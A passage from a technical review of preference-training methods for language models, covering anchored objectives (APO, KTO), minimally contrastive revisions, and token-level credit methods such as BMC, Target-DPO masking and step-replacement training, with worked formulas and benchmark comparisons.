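Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by the model's own performance. They train on half of the data with DPO and measure the loss on the other half, repeating this with three splits. Pairs with a high loss count as difficult, whatever their ratings or wording. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across training runs, and the order was similar even between different models, which suggests that difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

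Removing the more difficult half of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason difficult pairs hurt training, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in another dataset didn't help. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. Keeping 64% of the data worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, and keeping 81% worked best for one with 14 billion. A subtle correction may likewise be too hard for a small model to learn from but useful to a larger one, although Gao and colleagues didn't test edited pairs.

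CLAIR is meant to make small edits that improve an answer a lot, so Pang and colleagues' results apply only when the revision is not much better than the original. This probably happens fairly often, since GPT-4-turbo has to revise even answers with nothing wrong. If a judge rates the two versions nearly equal, a developer could train the model to imitate the revision without using the pair for preference training.

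## Anchored objectives: saying which probabilities should rise or fall

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' probabilities, so it ignores whether each answer has become more or less likely. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), the family of objectives that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published with CLAIR, still widens this gap but also compares an answer's probability with its value before training, called the anchor. DPO-Positive makes this comparison too, but only to keep the winning answer likely. APO has one variant that raises the probability of winning answers and another that lowers it, because the right direction depends on the model being trained.

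### Winning answers that are worse than the model's own

Suppose the winning answers in a dataset typically deserve 8 points out of 10 and the losing answers 6. A model that usually writes 7-point answers should become more likely to write the winning ones, but a model that usually writes 9-point answers would get worse if it did the same, even though every label is correct. D'Oosterlinck argues that the stronger model can still learn something useful from the pairs, since whatever makes an 8-point answer better than a 6-point one may also matter for 9-point answers. As it learns, the probabilities it assigns to both answers should fall, with the losing answer's falling more.

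This situation is common when developers reuse old data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, to estimate that about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probably fewer of the winning answers are worse than Llama's own, because a judge picked each one over an alternative and a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer.

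The abbreviation APO also stands for Adversarial Preference Optimization, another way of training on preferences, and for automatic prompt optimization, which changes a model's instructions rather than its parameters. Anchored Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), which appears in the reference list of *BA-DPO* (2026), is a different method with a similar name.

### The two losses

APO-zero is for winning answers that are better than what the target model usually writes:

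loss = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

APO-down is for winning answers that are worse:

loss = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

As before, r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards, which start at 0. The APO-zero loss has one term for each answer and falls when r_w rises or r_l falls. In the APO-down loss, the first term falls when the winning answer becomes less likely, and the second falls when the gap between r_w and r_l widens.

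The table applies the losses to the three updates that DPO could not tell apart in the earlier example.

| Movement | r_w | r_l | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner up, loser down | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.474 | −0.124 | −0.073 |
| Both up | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.474 | −0.116 | 0.068 |
| Both down | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.474 | −0.116 | −0.197 |

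APO-down clearly favours the update that lowers both answers' probabilities. APO-zero favours the one that raises the winner's and lowers the loser's, but only slightly at first, because σ is nearly linear near 0, so the loss is roughly proportional to the gap between the two rewards. The preference becomes clear as the rewards move further from 0. With a gap of 4, APO-zero's loss is −0.76 if the winner's and loser's rewards are 2 and −2, but −0.48 if they are 4 and 0 or 0 and −4. DPO's loss is 0.018 in all three cases.

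APO-zero also limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the losing answer less likely. While the winning answer is less likely than at the start of training, σ(r_w) is below 0.5, so the loss stays above −0.5 however unlikely the losing answer becomes. The loss can approach its minimum of −1 only if the winning answer becomes more likely, whereas DPO's loss can approach its minimum without this.

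### The gradients

The derivative of σ(z) is

δ(z) = σ(z) × (1 − σ(z))

This function is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks equally in both directions, to 0.105 at 2 or −2 and 0.007 at 5 or −5. An implicit reward changes by β for every unit of change in the answer's log-probability. Applying the chain rule to the two losses therefore gives these gradients, next to the one for DPO:

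DPO: −β × σ(r_l − r_w) × [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

APO-zero: −β × [δ(r_w) ∇log π(y_w | x) − δ(r_l) ∇log π(y_l | x)]

APO-down: β × [δ(r_w) ∇log π(y_w | x) − δ(r_w − r_l) (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))]

DPO pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, always with equal strength. APO-zero scales each push by its own factor, which depends on how far that answer's log-probability has already moved from its value under the reference model.

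Suppose that training has displaced both answers, so that r_w = −0.5 and r_l = −2. With β = 0.1, the winning answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the losing answer's by 20. The factors are:

- σ(r_l − r_w) = σ(−1.5) = 0.182
- δ(r_w) = 0.378 × 0.622 = 0.235
- δ(r_l) = 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105
- δ(r_w − r_l) = δ(1.5) = 0.149

The table gives the resulting pushes on the two log-probabilities, omitting the common factor β. The last column is their sum, which is the net push on any opening words the two answers share.

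| Objective | Winning answer | Losing answer | Shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.182 | −0.182 | 0 |
| APO-zero | +0.235 | −0.105 | +0.130 |
| APO-down | −0.086 | −0.149 | −0.235 |

The last column matters for edited pairs. DPO cannot directly restore the probability of a correct word in a shared opening, but APO-zero can. When the winner has the higher reward, APO-zero's net push on the opening is upward if the two rewards average below 0 and downward if they average above 0, which tends to keep the rewards centred on 0. APO-down's net push is −δ(r_w), so it always makes the shared opening less likely. That suits answers that are worse than the model's own throughout, but not a good answer in which a reviser has corrected one word.

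D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that both variants explicitly specify whether each likelihood should rise or fall. This holds for APO-zero and for the individual terms in APO-down, but APO-down's two terms push the winning answer in opposite directions. Once both answers have become less likely, the two terms balance when the winner's reward has fallen half as far as the loser's. For example, at r_l = −2, APO-down pushes the winner down if r_w is −0.5 and up if r_w is −1.5.

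### When the anchor takes effect

At the start of training, when both rewards are 0, DPO pushes the winner up and the loser down by 0.5 each, and APO-zero does the same with 0.25. These gradients differ only by a constant factor, which common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel, so APO-zero's first steps are almost the same as DPO's, including any harm they do. APO-down differs from the beginning because it pushes the loser down by 0.25 and doesn't push the winner.

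In the previous section's three-word example, DPO training on "No" over "Never" made "Yes" the most likely word. With APO-zero and the same β, the hidden embedding at first takes nearly the same path, and "No" falls from 99% to roughly 50%. By then "Never" has become so unlikely that its factor has shrunk, while the factor for "No" is still close to 0.25. The upward push on "No" begins to outweigh the downward push on "Never", and the probability of "No" then recovers. A developer who stopped training at the low point would still have a model that answers "Yes" about half the time.

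Recovery isn't certain in a real model, for two reasons. The anchor only adds a push, and pushes from other answers that share the same parameters can outweigh it. The push also weakens as an answer's reward moves away from its starting value, so it is weakest for the winning answers whose rewards have fallen most. If a winning answer's reward has fallen to −5, APO-zero's push to raise it is 0.007, less than a thirtieth of its initial strength. This weakening helps when labels are wrong, because APO-zero eventually stops pushing on an answer that keeps moving the other way, whereas DPO pushes harder the more confidently the model contradicts the label.

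D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the rewards for winning and losing answers on 100 held-out pairs from each of their four datasets. APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both, and APO-down the lowest. DPO's rewards stayed close to APO-zero's in the first steps, as expected from the formulas, and then fell towards APO-down's. They think this explains why DPO was not the best objective on any of the datasets.

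The anchor applies to the change in an answer's probability during training, not to the probability itself. In a CLAIR pair, the loser starts out very likely because the target model wrote it, and the winner starts out much less likely. After training on CLAIR data, the gap had narrowed, but the losers were still more likely. Some later objectives drop the reference model and compare the two probabilities directly, so on edited pairs they would first have to close this gap.

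### KTO and the unpaired form of APO-zero

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, already contained something close to APO-zero. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO doesn't need pairs, because each example is a single answer labeled desirable or undesirable. The loss compares the answer's reward r with a reference point z. Apart from constants and optional weights, it is −σ(r − z) for a desirable answer and −σ(z − r) for an undesirable one.

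The reference point estimates how far the target model has moved from the reference model overall, measured as a KL divergence. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the software pairs each prompt with an answer to another prompt in the same batch and measures how much the model's probability for this mismatched answer has changed. An answer counts as a gain only if its reward exceeds the reference point.

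D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a paired form of KTO in their main comparison. If one adds the terms for the two answers in a pair, the loss is

loss = −σ(r_w − z) − σ(z − r_l)

With z = 0 this becomes −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1, which is APO-zero minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect training, so the two objectives differ only in the value of the anchor. With z = 0.5 and the rewards from the example above, the upward push on the winner would be 0.197 and the downward push on the loser 0.070, compared with 0.235 and 0.105 for APO-zero.

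The APO paper argues, though, that KTO's labels are a problem because whether an answer is desirable depends on the model. A good example for a weak model may be a bad one for a strong model. KTO's reference point accounts for how far training has moved the model but not for how good the model was to begin with.

APO-zero also works without pairs. Its unpaired form splits each pair into two separate examples and fixes KTO's reference point at 0, so it needs no mismatched answers and runs faster. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' runs, unpaired KTO took 40% to 54% longer. KTO did better on CLAIR pairs and judged off-policy pairs, while unpaired APO-zero did better on the other two datasets.

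For any given pair, the paired and unpaired forms of APO-zero add up to the same loss, but their results differed widely on CLAIR data. The best gain on MixEval-Hard, the paper's main benchmark, was 7.65 points with the paired form and 1.40 with the unpaired one. On judged on-policy data, the best gains were 4.65 and 4.35. The gap on CLAIR data may be partly because the paired form puts both answers in the same update, so the pushes on their shared text largely cancel out. When the answers are in different batches, the model first moves towards the whole of one text and later away from most of it. This would do more damage when the answers have more text in common. However, CLAIR's pairs overlap only slightly more than the judged ones, so differences between individual runs may also have contributed.

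### Choosing a variant

The choice of variant depends on how the dataset compares with the target model.

| Compared with the target model's usual answers | Desired change | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Winner better, loser no better | Raise the winner, lower the loser | APO-zero |
| Both worse | Lower both, the loser further | APO-down |
| Both better | Raise both, the winner further | Neither |

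The last case can arise when a small model trains on the answers of two much larger ones. APO-zero would make the losing answer less likely even though the model could learn from it. Reversing the roles in APO-down gives −σ(r_l) − σ(r_w − r_l), a loss that would make both answers more likely, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test it. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers is a simpler option.

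CLAIR data call for APO-zero, because a successful revision is better than the target model's own answer. Judged on-policy pairs also call for APO-zero, but the choice matters less, because the better of two answers by the same model is only slightly better than its average answer. The paper's experiments were consistent with this rule. APO-zero did best on both of these datasets, and APO-down did best on judged answers from other, mostly weaker models. On pairs whose winner was an unrevised answer from a stronger model, plain supervised fine-tuning beat every preference objective, so the best training method doesn't depend only on the relative quality of the winner.

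The rule applies one variant to a whole dataset, so if 80% of UltraFeedback's winners come from weaker models, the 20% that don't are still trained with APO-down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the variant for each pair separately, using an existing reward model to score the answers before training. A developer could then compare the winner's score with that of a new answer from the target model. This would bring back some of the problems APO leaves aside, since a reward model biased toward long answers would put long winners in the wrong group.

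Training on weak pairs doesn't always require an anchor. The slides for Geng and Lambert's talk *Research in the Wild* (2026) describe a model that solved 76.0% of the problems on a mathematics test before training with DPO on weak data and 81.5% after. A model trained with DPO can learn from the difference between two answers without imitating either. APO-down is designed to produce this outcome, whereas DPO produces it only if its pushes on the two answers' probabilities happen to combine that way.

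### Later use

Neither APO loss depends on how a pair was made, and developers who adopted APO mostly used it on pairs that were not made by revision. The best-documented case is SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters that can answer directly or reason at length first. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the developers applied APO after supervised fine-tuning. They used the public Tulu 3 preference dataset for direct answers and made new pairs for answers with reasoning. In the new pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the winner and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the loser.

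Such pairs have a large quality gap and are not minimally contrastive, and SmolLM3 wrote neither answer. Because Qwen3-32B is much stronger than a model with 3 billion parameters, APO-zero would be the choice under the rule above. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a similar dataset, with a stronger model's unrevised answers as winners, and APO did worse on it than fine-tuning. The difference is that the losers here also came from a model other than the one being trained.

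Hugging Face says that APO outperformed the alternatives in internal tests, but its announcement gives no figures for this comparison. The company reports that the model improved in mathematics, science, programming, chat and other areas after the APO stage, but did worse on tests with very long inputs. The developers attributed this decline mainly to an earlier training stage that focused on reasoning, and noted that the APO data contained no texts longer than 24,000 tokens. They restored the lost performance by averaging several APO-trained versions of the model and mixing the result with an earlier version, with a weight of 0.9 for the average and 0.1 for the earlier version.

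Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of the same project, compares APO with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, GRPO nearly doubled the score that SmolLM3's direct-answer mode reached with offline methods such as APO. Without a penalty for long answers, though, the model began writing long chains of reasoning even in direct-answer mode.

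GRPO had the advantages of training on mathematics problems with verified solutions and on answers the model wrote during training, whereas the APO pairs covered many subjects and stayed fixed. The result is a reason to prefer reinforcement learning where software can check the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Liquid AI, which develops small models for phones and laptops, used both APO and CLAIR to train its LFM2 models (*LFM2 Technical Report*, 2025). The developers collected about one million conversations and had the fine-tuned model write five new answers to each. Several language models scored these along with the existing answers. The highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, with ties going to the model's own answer. The developers then refined the winners with CLAIR, but only in the instruction-following data. About 700,000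 conversations remained after filtering.

This differs from the original procedure, in which the reviser edits the losing answer. A refined winner is close to the earlier winner, but not necessarily to the loser. If the lowest-scoring answer stays in the pair, refinement widens the quality gap but does little to minimize other differences between the two answers.

The loss in the *LFM2 Technical Report* combines DPO with APO-zero. It first divides each reward by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't dominate. The DPO and APO-zero parts each have their own weight, so either method alone is a special case of the formula. An example in the report gives the DPO part a weight of 1 and the APO-zero part a weight of 0.2, and also requires the winner to lead by a margin of 0.1. If the rewards after division are again −0.5 and −2, the combined loss pushes the winner up by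 0.245 and the loser down by 0.219, leaving out β and the division by length. The APO-zero part makes the push on the winner larger than the push on the loser, but most of both comes from DPO.

When the two answers in an edited pair differ in length, dividing by length means the terms for their shared opening no longer cancel. In the pair about Paris restaurants, for example, each word of the shorter losing answer would count about 21% more than a word of the revision. The DPO part of the loss would then, on balance, push down the probability of the shared opening, although nothing is wrong with it. The APO-zero part can counteract this once the rewards have fallen far enough.

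The report credits CLAIR with LFM2's strong instruction-following results. For example, the 1.2-billion-parameter version scored 74.89% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit requirements such as a word limit, while the larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.98%. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and every stage of training, so the comparison can't show how much the revisions or the anchored loss contributed.

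## Putting the credit on the edited words

APO specifies whether training should raise or lower the likelihood of each answer as a whole, so training affects every word of a revision, including those the reviser only copied. Software can also compare the revision with the original to find the words that changed, and give them more weight in the loss. Researchers call this token-level credit.

Such a method assumes that particular words changed, that the change made the answer better, and that training on the changed words helps with new prompts. Each claim needs its own evidence, and comparing the two texts can establish only the first.

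### Finding the changed words

Most of these methods use Levenshtein distance, but count whole tokens instead of characters. Suppose a user asks which number comes first when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are in descending order. The losing answer is "The first number in order is 13" and the winning answer is "The first number in descending order is 99". With each word as one token, the best alignment is:

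| Losing answer | Winning answer | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| The first number in | The first number in | keep |
| (nothing) | descending | insert |
| order is | order is | keep |
| 13 | 99 | replace |

The distance is 2, for one insertion and one replacement. To find it, software fills in a grid in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the losing answer and the first j words of the winning answer:

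D(i, j) = min[D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c]

The options are to delete a word, insert one, or match two words, where c is 0 if the words are the same and 1 if they differ. Tracing the path with the lowest total back through the grid gives the alignment. Comparing the words position by position would fail here, because every word after "descending" has moved by one place.

An inserted word has no counterpart in the losing answer, so there is no particular word to penalise. For example, when "will be a leap year" becomes "will not be a leap year", the alignment marks "not" in the winning answer and nothing in the losing one. Moved text is also a problem. If a reviser moves a correct sentence to the start of an answer, the alignment marks it as deleted in one place and inserted in another, so a method that penalises deleted words will penalise the sentence even though it is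 correct.

### BMC's weighted loss

Jiang and colleagues use this alignment in the modeling phase of BMC, which follows the revision of the pairs. They keep the form of the DPO loss but multiply each token's term in the implicit reward by a weight λ:

r(x, y) = β Σᵢ λᵢ log [π(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)]

λᵢ = 1 + min(1/pᵢ, δ) if the token changed, and 1 otherwise

Here pᵢ is the target model's current probability for the token, and δ is a cap. The software treats the weight λ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the model can't lower its loss by changing λ. Since 1/pᵢ is never below 1, every changed token counts at least twice as much as an unchanged one.

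Suppose the target model gives "99" a probability of 0.4, up from 0.2 under the reference model. With a cap of 3, the weight is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. With β = 0.05, the token contributes 0.05 × 3.5 × log 2 = 0.121 to the winning answer's reward, compared with 0.035 in ordinary DPO. The weight falls as the model learns the token:

| Probability of the changed token | Weight with δ = 3 | Weight with δ = 2 |
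|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The words before the first edit have a weight of 1 in both answers, so their terms still cancel exactly.

In the winning answer, a low probability for a changed token means that the model hasn't yet learned the correction, which is a good reason to give that token a higher weight. In the losing answer, Jiang and colleagues decided against giving likelier wrong tokens a higher weight, even though these seem to deserve a larger penalty. They made this choice after grouping neighbouring changed tokens into spans and measuring the tokens' probabilities during DPO training. A wrong span typically began with an unlikely token, followed by much likelier ones.

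In the wrong answer "The first person on the moon was Buzz Aldrin", the mistake is the choice of "Buzz". The model might give "Buzz" a probability of 0.05 but "Aldrin" a probability of 0.98, because "Aldrin" naturally follows "Buzz". A strong penalty on "Aldrin" would mostly teach the model to get a real astronaut's name wrong. With a cap of 3, BMC gives "Buzz" a weight of 4 and "Aldrin" a weight of 2.02.

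The rule is less suitable for mistakes the model makes confidently. If a widespread misconception leads the model to give the first wrong token a probability of 0.9, the weight is only 2.11, even though the model will make this mistake almost every time.

### What the weights add

Jiang and colleagues varied the cap δ in question-answering experiments. With δ = 1, every changed token has a fixed weight of 2, and accuracy was lower than with larger caps. Accuracy peaked at about δ = 3 and fell beyond that, probably because the updates on a few tokens became too large. Every cap they tried did better than ordinary DPO. For general chat they chose δ = 2, which keeps the weight of every changed token between 2 and 3, so the weight is nearly fixed.

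To separate the effect of the weights from that of the revisions, they trained on the same revised pairs with and without the weights. The weights raised accuracy on question answering from 63.4% to 65.1%, and Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.6 to 22.4. They also tried the weights on the original, unedited pairs. The table gives the gain in points over ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

| Test | Gain on revised pairs | Gain on original pairs |
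|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Scores rose in every comparison, which is some evidence that training with the weights helps on new prompts, although the gains on AlpacaEval 2 are not much larger than the sampling error of a single score. But the weights helped almost as much on pairs whose answers were written separately. In those pairs, the alignment marks a large part of both answers as changed, so it gives little information about which words matter. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and less from locating the edits.

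The weights may also help by making training steadier. Jiang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback's original pairs into six groups by edit distance and measured the average gradient size in each. With ordinary DPO, it rose from 4.9 in the group with the second-smallest distances to 13.0 in the group with the largest. With the weights, it stayed between 8.4 and 9.0 across the same groups, so pairs with many differences no longer dominated the updates.

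They also compared BMC with a more direct way of finding the important words, in which a language model scores every token by how much it improves or harms the answer. On the original pairs, training with these scores improved on ordinary DPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, but by at most 0.2 points on the other three tests. None of these experiments tests whether the marked words are the ones that made an answer better.

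### Earlier designs

BMC's closest predecessor is FIGA, which Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, presented as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, answer prompts from existing datasets, and kept the prompts on which a reward model scored its answer low and the dataset's answer high. ChatGPT then decided what was wrong with Alpaca's answer (too little detail, an inaccuracy, poor structure, or another fault such as harmful content) and made small corrections, with the dataset's answer as a guide. Levenshtein distance gives the changed tokens, and the loss uses three fixed weights a, b and c:

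loss = −a Σ log π(new tokens) − c Σ log π(kept tokens) + b Σ log π(removed tokens)

The first two sums run over the revised answer and the third over the original one. Kept tokens in the original answer have no weight, so training never pushes their probability down.

FIGA has no reference model and no σ function to flatten the loss. In DPO, the gradient from a pair shrinks once the model ranks the two answers correctly by a wide margin. In FIGA, the loss falls by b each time a removed token's log-probability falls by 1, however unlikely the token already is, so the loss sets no limit on how far training can lower that token's probability.

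Guo and colleagues report that FIGA beat the model it started from by 3.2 points and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, by 1.8. When Jiang and colleagues ran FIGA as a baseline, it lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 59.0% to 55.8% on question answering and from 47.6% to 44.6% on mathematics. However, their formula for FIGA leaves out the kept tokens, which is the same as setting c to 0. That loss has no term to keep up the probability of the rest of the answer while training changes the edited words, so the comparison may be unfair to FIGA.

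*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) describes RLMEC, which trains a reward model to rewrite wrong solutions with as few edits as possible. The reward model's output provides a score for each token during reinforcement learning. FIGA and BMC need a finished revision of every answer they train on, whereas a trained reward model can also score answers that nobody has revised. The quality of its scores depends on the quality of its corrections.

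In RLHF-V, a method from late 2023 for models that describe images, human annotators corrected the parts of a description that didn't match the picture, and a modified DPO loss gave the corrected segments more weight than the rest. Deleting a mention of a dog that isn't in the picture fixes an actual error, whereas a word changed in a language model's revision may be just a matter of taste.

### Faulty lines of code

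For computer programs, tests can show whether an edit made a difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, made preference pairs from debugging, with a method that they later renamed Target-DPO:

1. GPT-4o writes a programming task, a program and a set of tests.
2. If the program fails, a language model receives the error message and repairs the program, up to five times.
3. The version that passes becomes the winner, and a randomly chosen earlier version becomes the loser.
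4. Software compares the two versions line by line. It finds the longest sequence of lines that both contain in the same order, and marks all other lines as changed.

In one example, the faulty program calculates a sample variance by dividing by the number of values instead of that number minus one. On the first attempt, 36.7% of the programs passed, and 67.5% had passed by the end. Wu and colleagues used only programs that failed at first and passed later. They also removed pairs that differed only in comments, formatting or variable names, which left 59,302 pairs.

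Since the rest of the program is identical, the changed lines together must be why one version passes and the other fails. This is stronger evidence than a reviser's opinion, but GPT-4o wrote the tests, so a program may pass a wrong test. Also, if several lines changed, the result doesn't show which of them fixed the program. Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the tests would show this with little extra work.

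The loss is DPO with one modification. The winner's reward still covers the whole program, but the loser's reward covers only the changed lines:

r_l = β Σ log [π(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)], summed over tokens in changed lines

Wu and colleagues call this masking. In ordinary DPO, code before the first edit has no effect because its terms cancel. With masking, that code counts only in the winner, so training makes it more likely. Masking also stops training from pushing down the probability of correct code that both answers share after the first edit, as DPO can.

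The table compares several ways of training on these pairs by the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over the basic and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no instruction training, every preference loss includes a fine-tuning term on the winner.

| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
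| None | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| Preference loss on whole programs | 75.5 | 63.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on winners | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Masking | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| Masking, but with one or two lines around each change included | 76.4 | 79.5 |

Preference training on whole programs made both models slightly worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got worse even though the preference loss included a term for fine-tuning on the winning programs, which added 16.8 points when used alone. The penalty on the losing program, most of which was correct, apparently cancelled this gain. Adding back even a line or two of unchanged code around each change also lowered the scores, so it matters which lines are penalized.

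Masking did best, but most of its gain doesn't require the faulty version. Fine-tuning on the corrected programs accounts for 16.8 of the 18.3 points gained by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 3.1 of the 4.5 points gained by CodeQwen. The penalty on faulty lines added about 1.5 points in each case.

Wu and colleagues also tried masking the unchanged lines in both versions, so that training used only the edits. The models then lost the ability to write complete programs, and the benchmarks gave no usable results. Jiang and colleagues' version of FIGA also gave unchanged words no weight and did badly. Putting the credit on the edited words therefore seems to work only if training also protects the words around them.

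### Replacing one step and checking the outcome

In a long solution to a hard problem, a mistake in one step can spoil everything after it. Researchers can replace a single step, let the model continue from there and check whether the final result improves. This tests the effect of the edit directly, without relying on a reviser's or a judge's opinion of the step.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a calculator or a web search. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow then reruns the later steps or predicts their result, and counts the original step as responsible for the failure if any correction leads to success. It keeps the smallest of the successful corrections. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%)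 on four benchmarks.

The strength of the evidence from these repairs depends on how the researchers checked the outcome. On MBPP, they ran each repaired program against its tests, and 201 of the 488 programs that had failed now passed. On two benchmarks that require web searches, a language model graded the results. People reviewed 30 repairs from each benchmark and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge. For arithmetic problems, the paper describes the check as execution in one passage and as a language model's prediction in others.

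An agent can also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Repeating the run from the same point with the original step still in place would test for this, but Bonagiri and colleagues report no such control. By their definition, every step marked as responsible should have a correction that reverses the outcome, but the reported figures range from 68% to 84%. Some of the reversals were probably not repeatable.

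The prompt for writing corrections also included the right answer, which the model was told not to use directly. Without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on one of the search benchmarks but rose from 54% to 61% on MBPP. Small corrections weren't always the most effective. On MBPP, a method that had the model criticise and rewrite its whole program repaired 80% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training models on the pairs of wrong and corrected steps but leave this to future work, so their results concern the cause of a failure and not the effect of training.

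Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *InT*. InT stands for Intervention Training, where an intervention is a replacement for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The model that wrote the solution compares it with a correct reference solution, finds the first error and writes a new step, usually in fewer than 200 tokens. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that contain the final answer. The model then continues from the new step without seeing the reference solution.

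The test used 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The table shows how often the model succeeded from different starting points.

| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
| Those steps and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
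| Those steps and a replacement, written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| Those steps and a replacement, written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

The two columns are slightly inconsistent. The paper gives 32 attempts per problem, but solving 29 of 334 problems would then require a success rate of at least 0.27%, which is higher than the reported rate. The rates would be consistent with 128 attempts. The replacement still made a large difference by either measure.

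Deleting the wrong step and having the model write its own next step worked about as badly as letting it continue from the mistake. The successful attempts depended on what the replacement step contained, much of which came from the reference solution. A replacement can work like a hint by pointing to the right method without giving the answer. The experiment shows that the replacement causes more attempts to succeed, but not that the old step was the only thing wrong with the solution.

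### Training on the replaced step

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on these replacements with supervised fine-tuning. The wrong step therefore doesn't appear in the loss, and it becomes less likely only because the new step becomes more likely. The training text is the model's own steps up to the error, followed by the replacement, without the rest of the solution.

Yang and colleagues compared several versions on 235 problems. The version they chose solved 202. Leaving the steps before the error out of training lowered that to 162, which agrees with the finding on code that training also needs to support the unchanged text around an edit. Adding the continuation after the replacement to the chosen version's training lowered its score to 111. Yang and colleagues think copying complete solutions narrows the range of approaches the model tries.

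After fine-tuning the model on replacements for 1,076 problems, they trained it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives results in percent on four sets of competition problems not used in training. On AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
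| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning on fully rewritten solutions, then reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuning on replaced steps, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone provided almost 12 of the nearly 14 points gained on IMO-AnswerBench, the result that Yang and colleagues emphasise. Their version of the test has only 40 problems, so the remaining 2 points amount to less than one problem. The gain of 5.5 points on Apex Shortlist is better evidence that training on replaced steps helps with new problems.

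Replacing one step also did better than rewriting the whole solution on three of the four tests. This may be because the training text was already likely under the model, rather than because the credit falls on the right step. A solution with one new step is mostly the model's own text, and Yang and colleagues found that the model assigned higher probability to such solutions before fine-tuning than to full rewrites, reference solutions or solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Across these sources, the more likely the training text was, the better the models did after fine-tuning. They note that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. To separate the two explanations, one could replace a randomly chosen correct step with an equally short paraphrase and train on that.

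## Results against standard preference learning

Two research groups have compared edited pairs directly with ordinary ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the same model separately on CLAIR pairs and on three other datasets built from the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues ran plain DPO on the same preference data before and after revision. Edited pairs gave better results in most of these comparisons, but the size of the improvement depends on the test, the training objective and how the researchers chose the final model.

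### The CLAIR experiment

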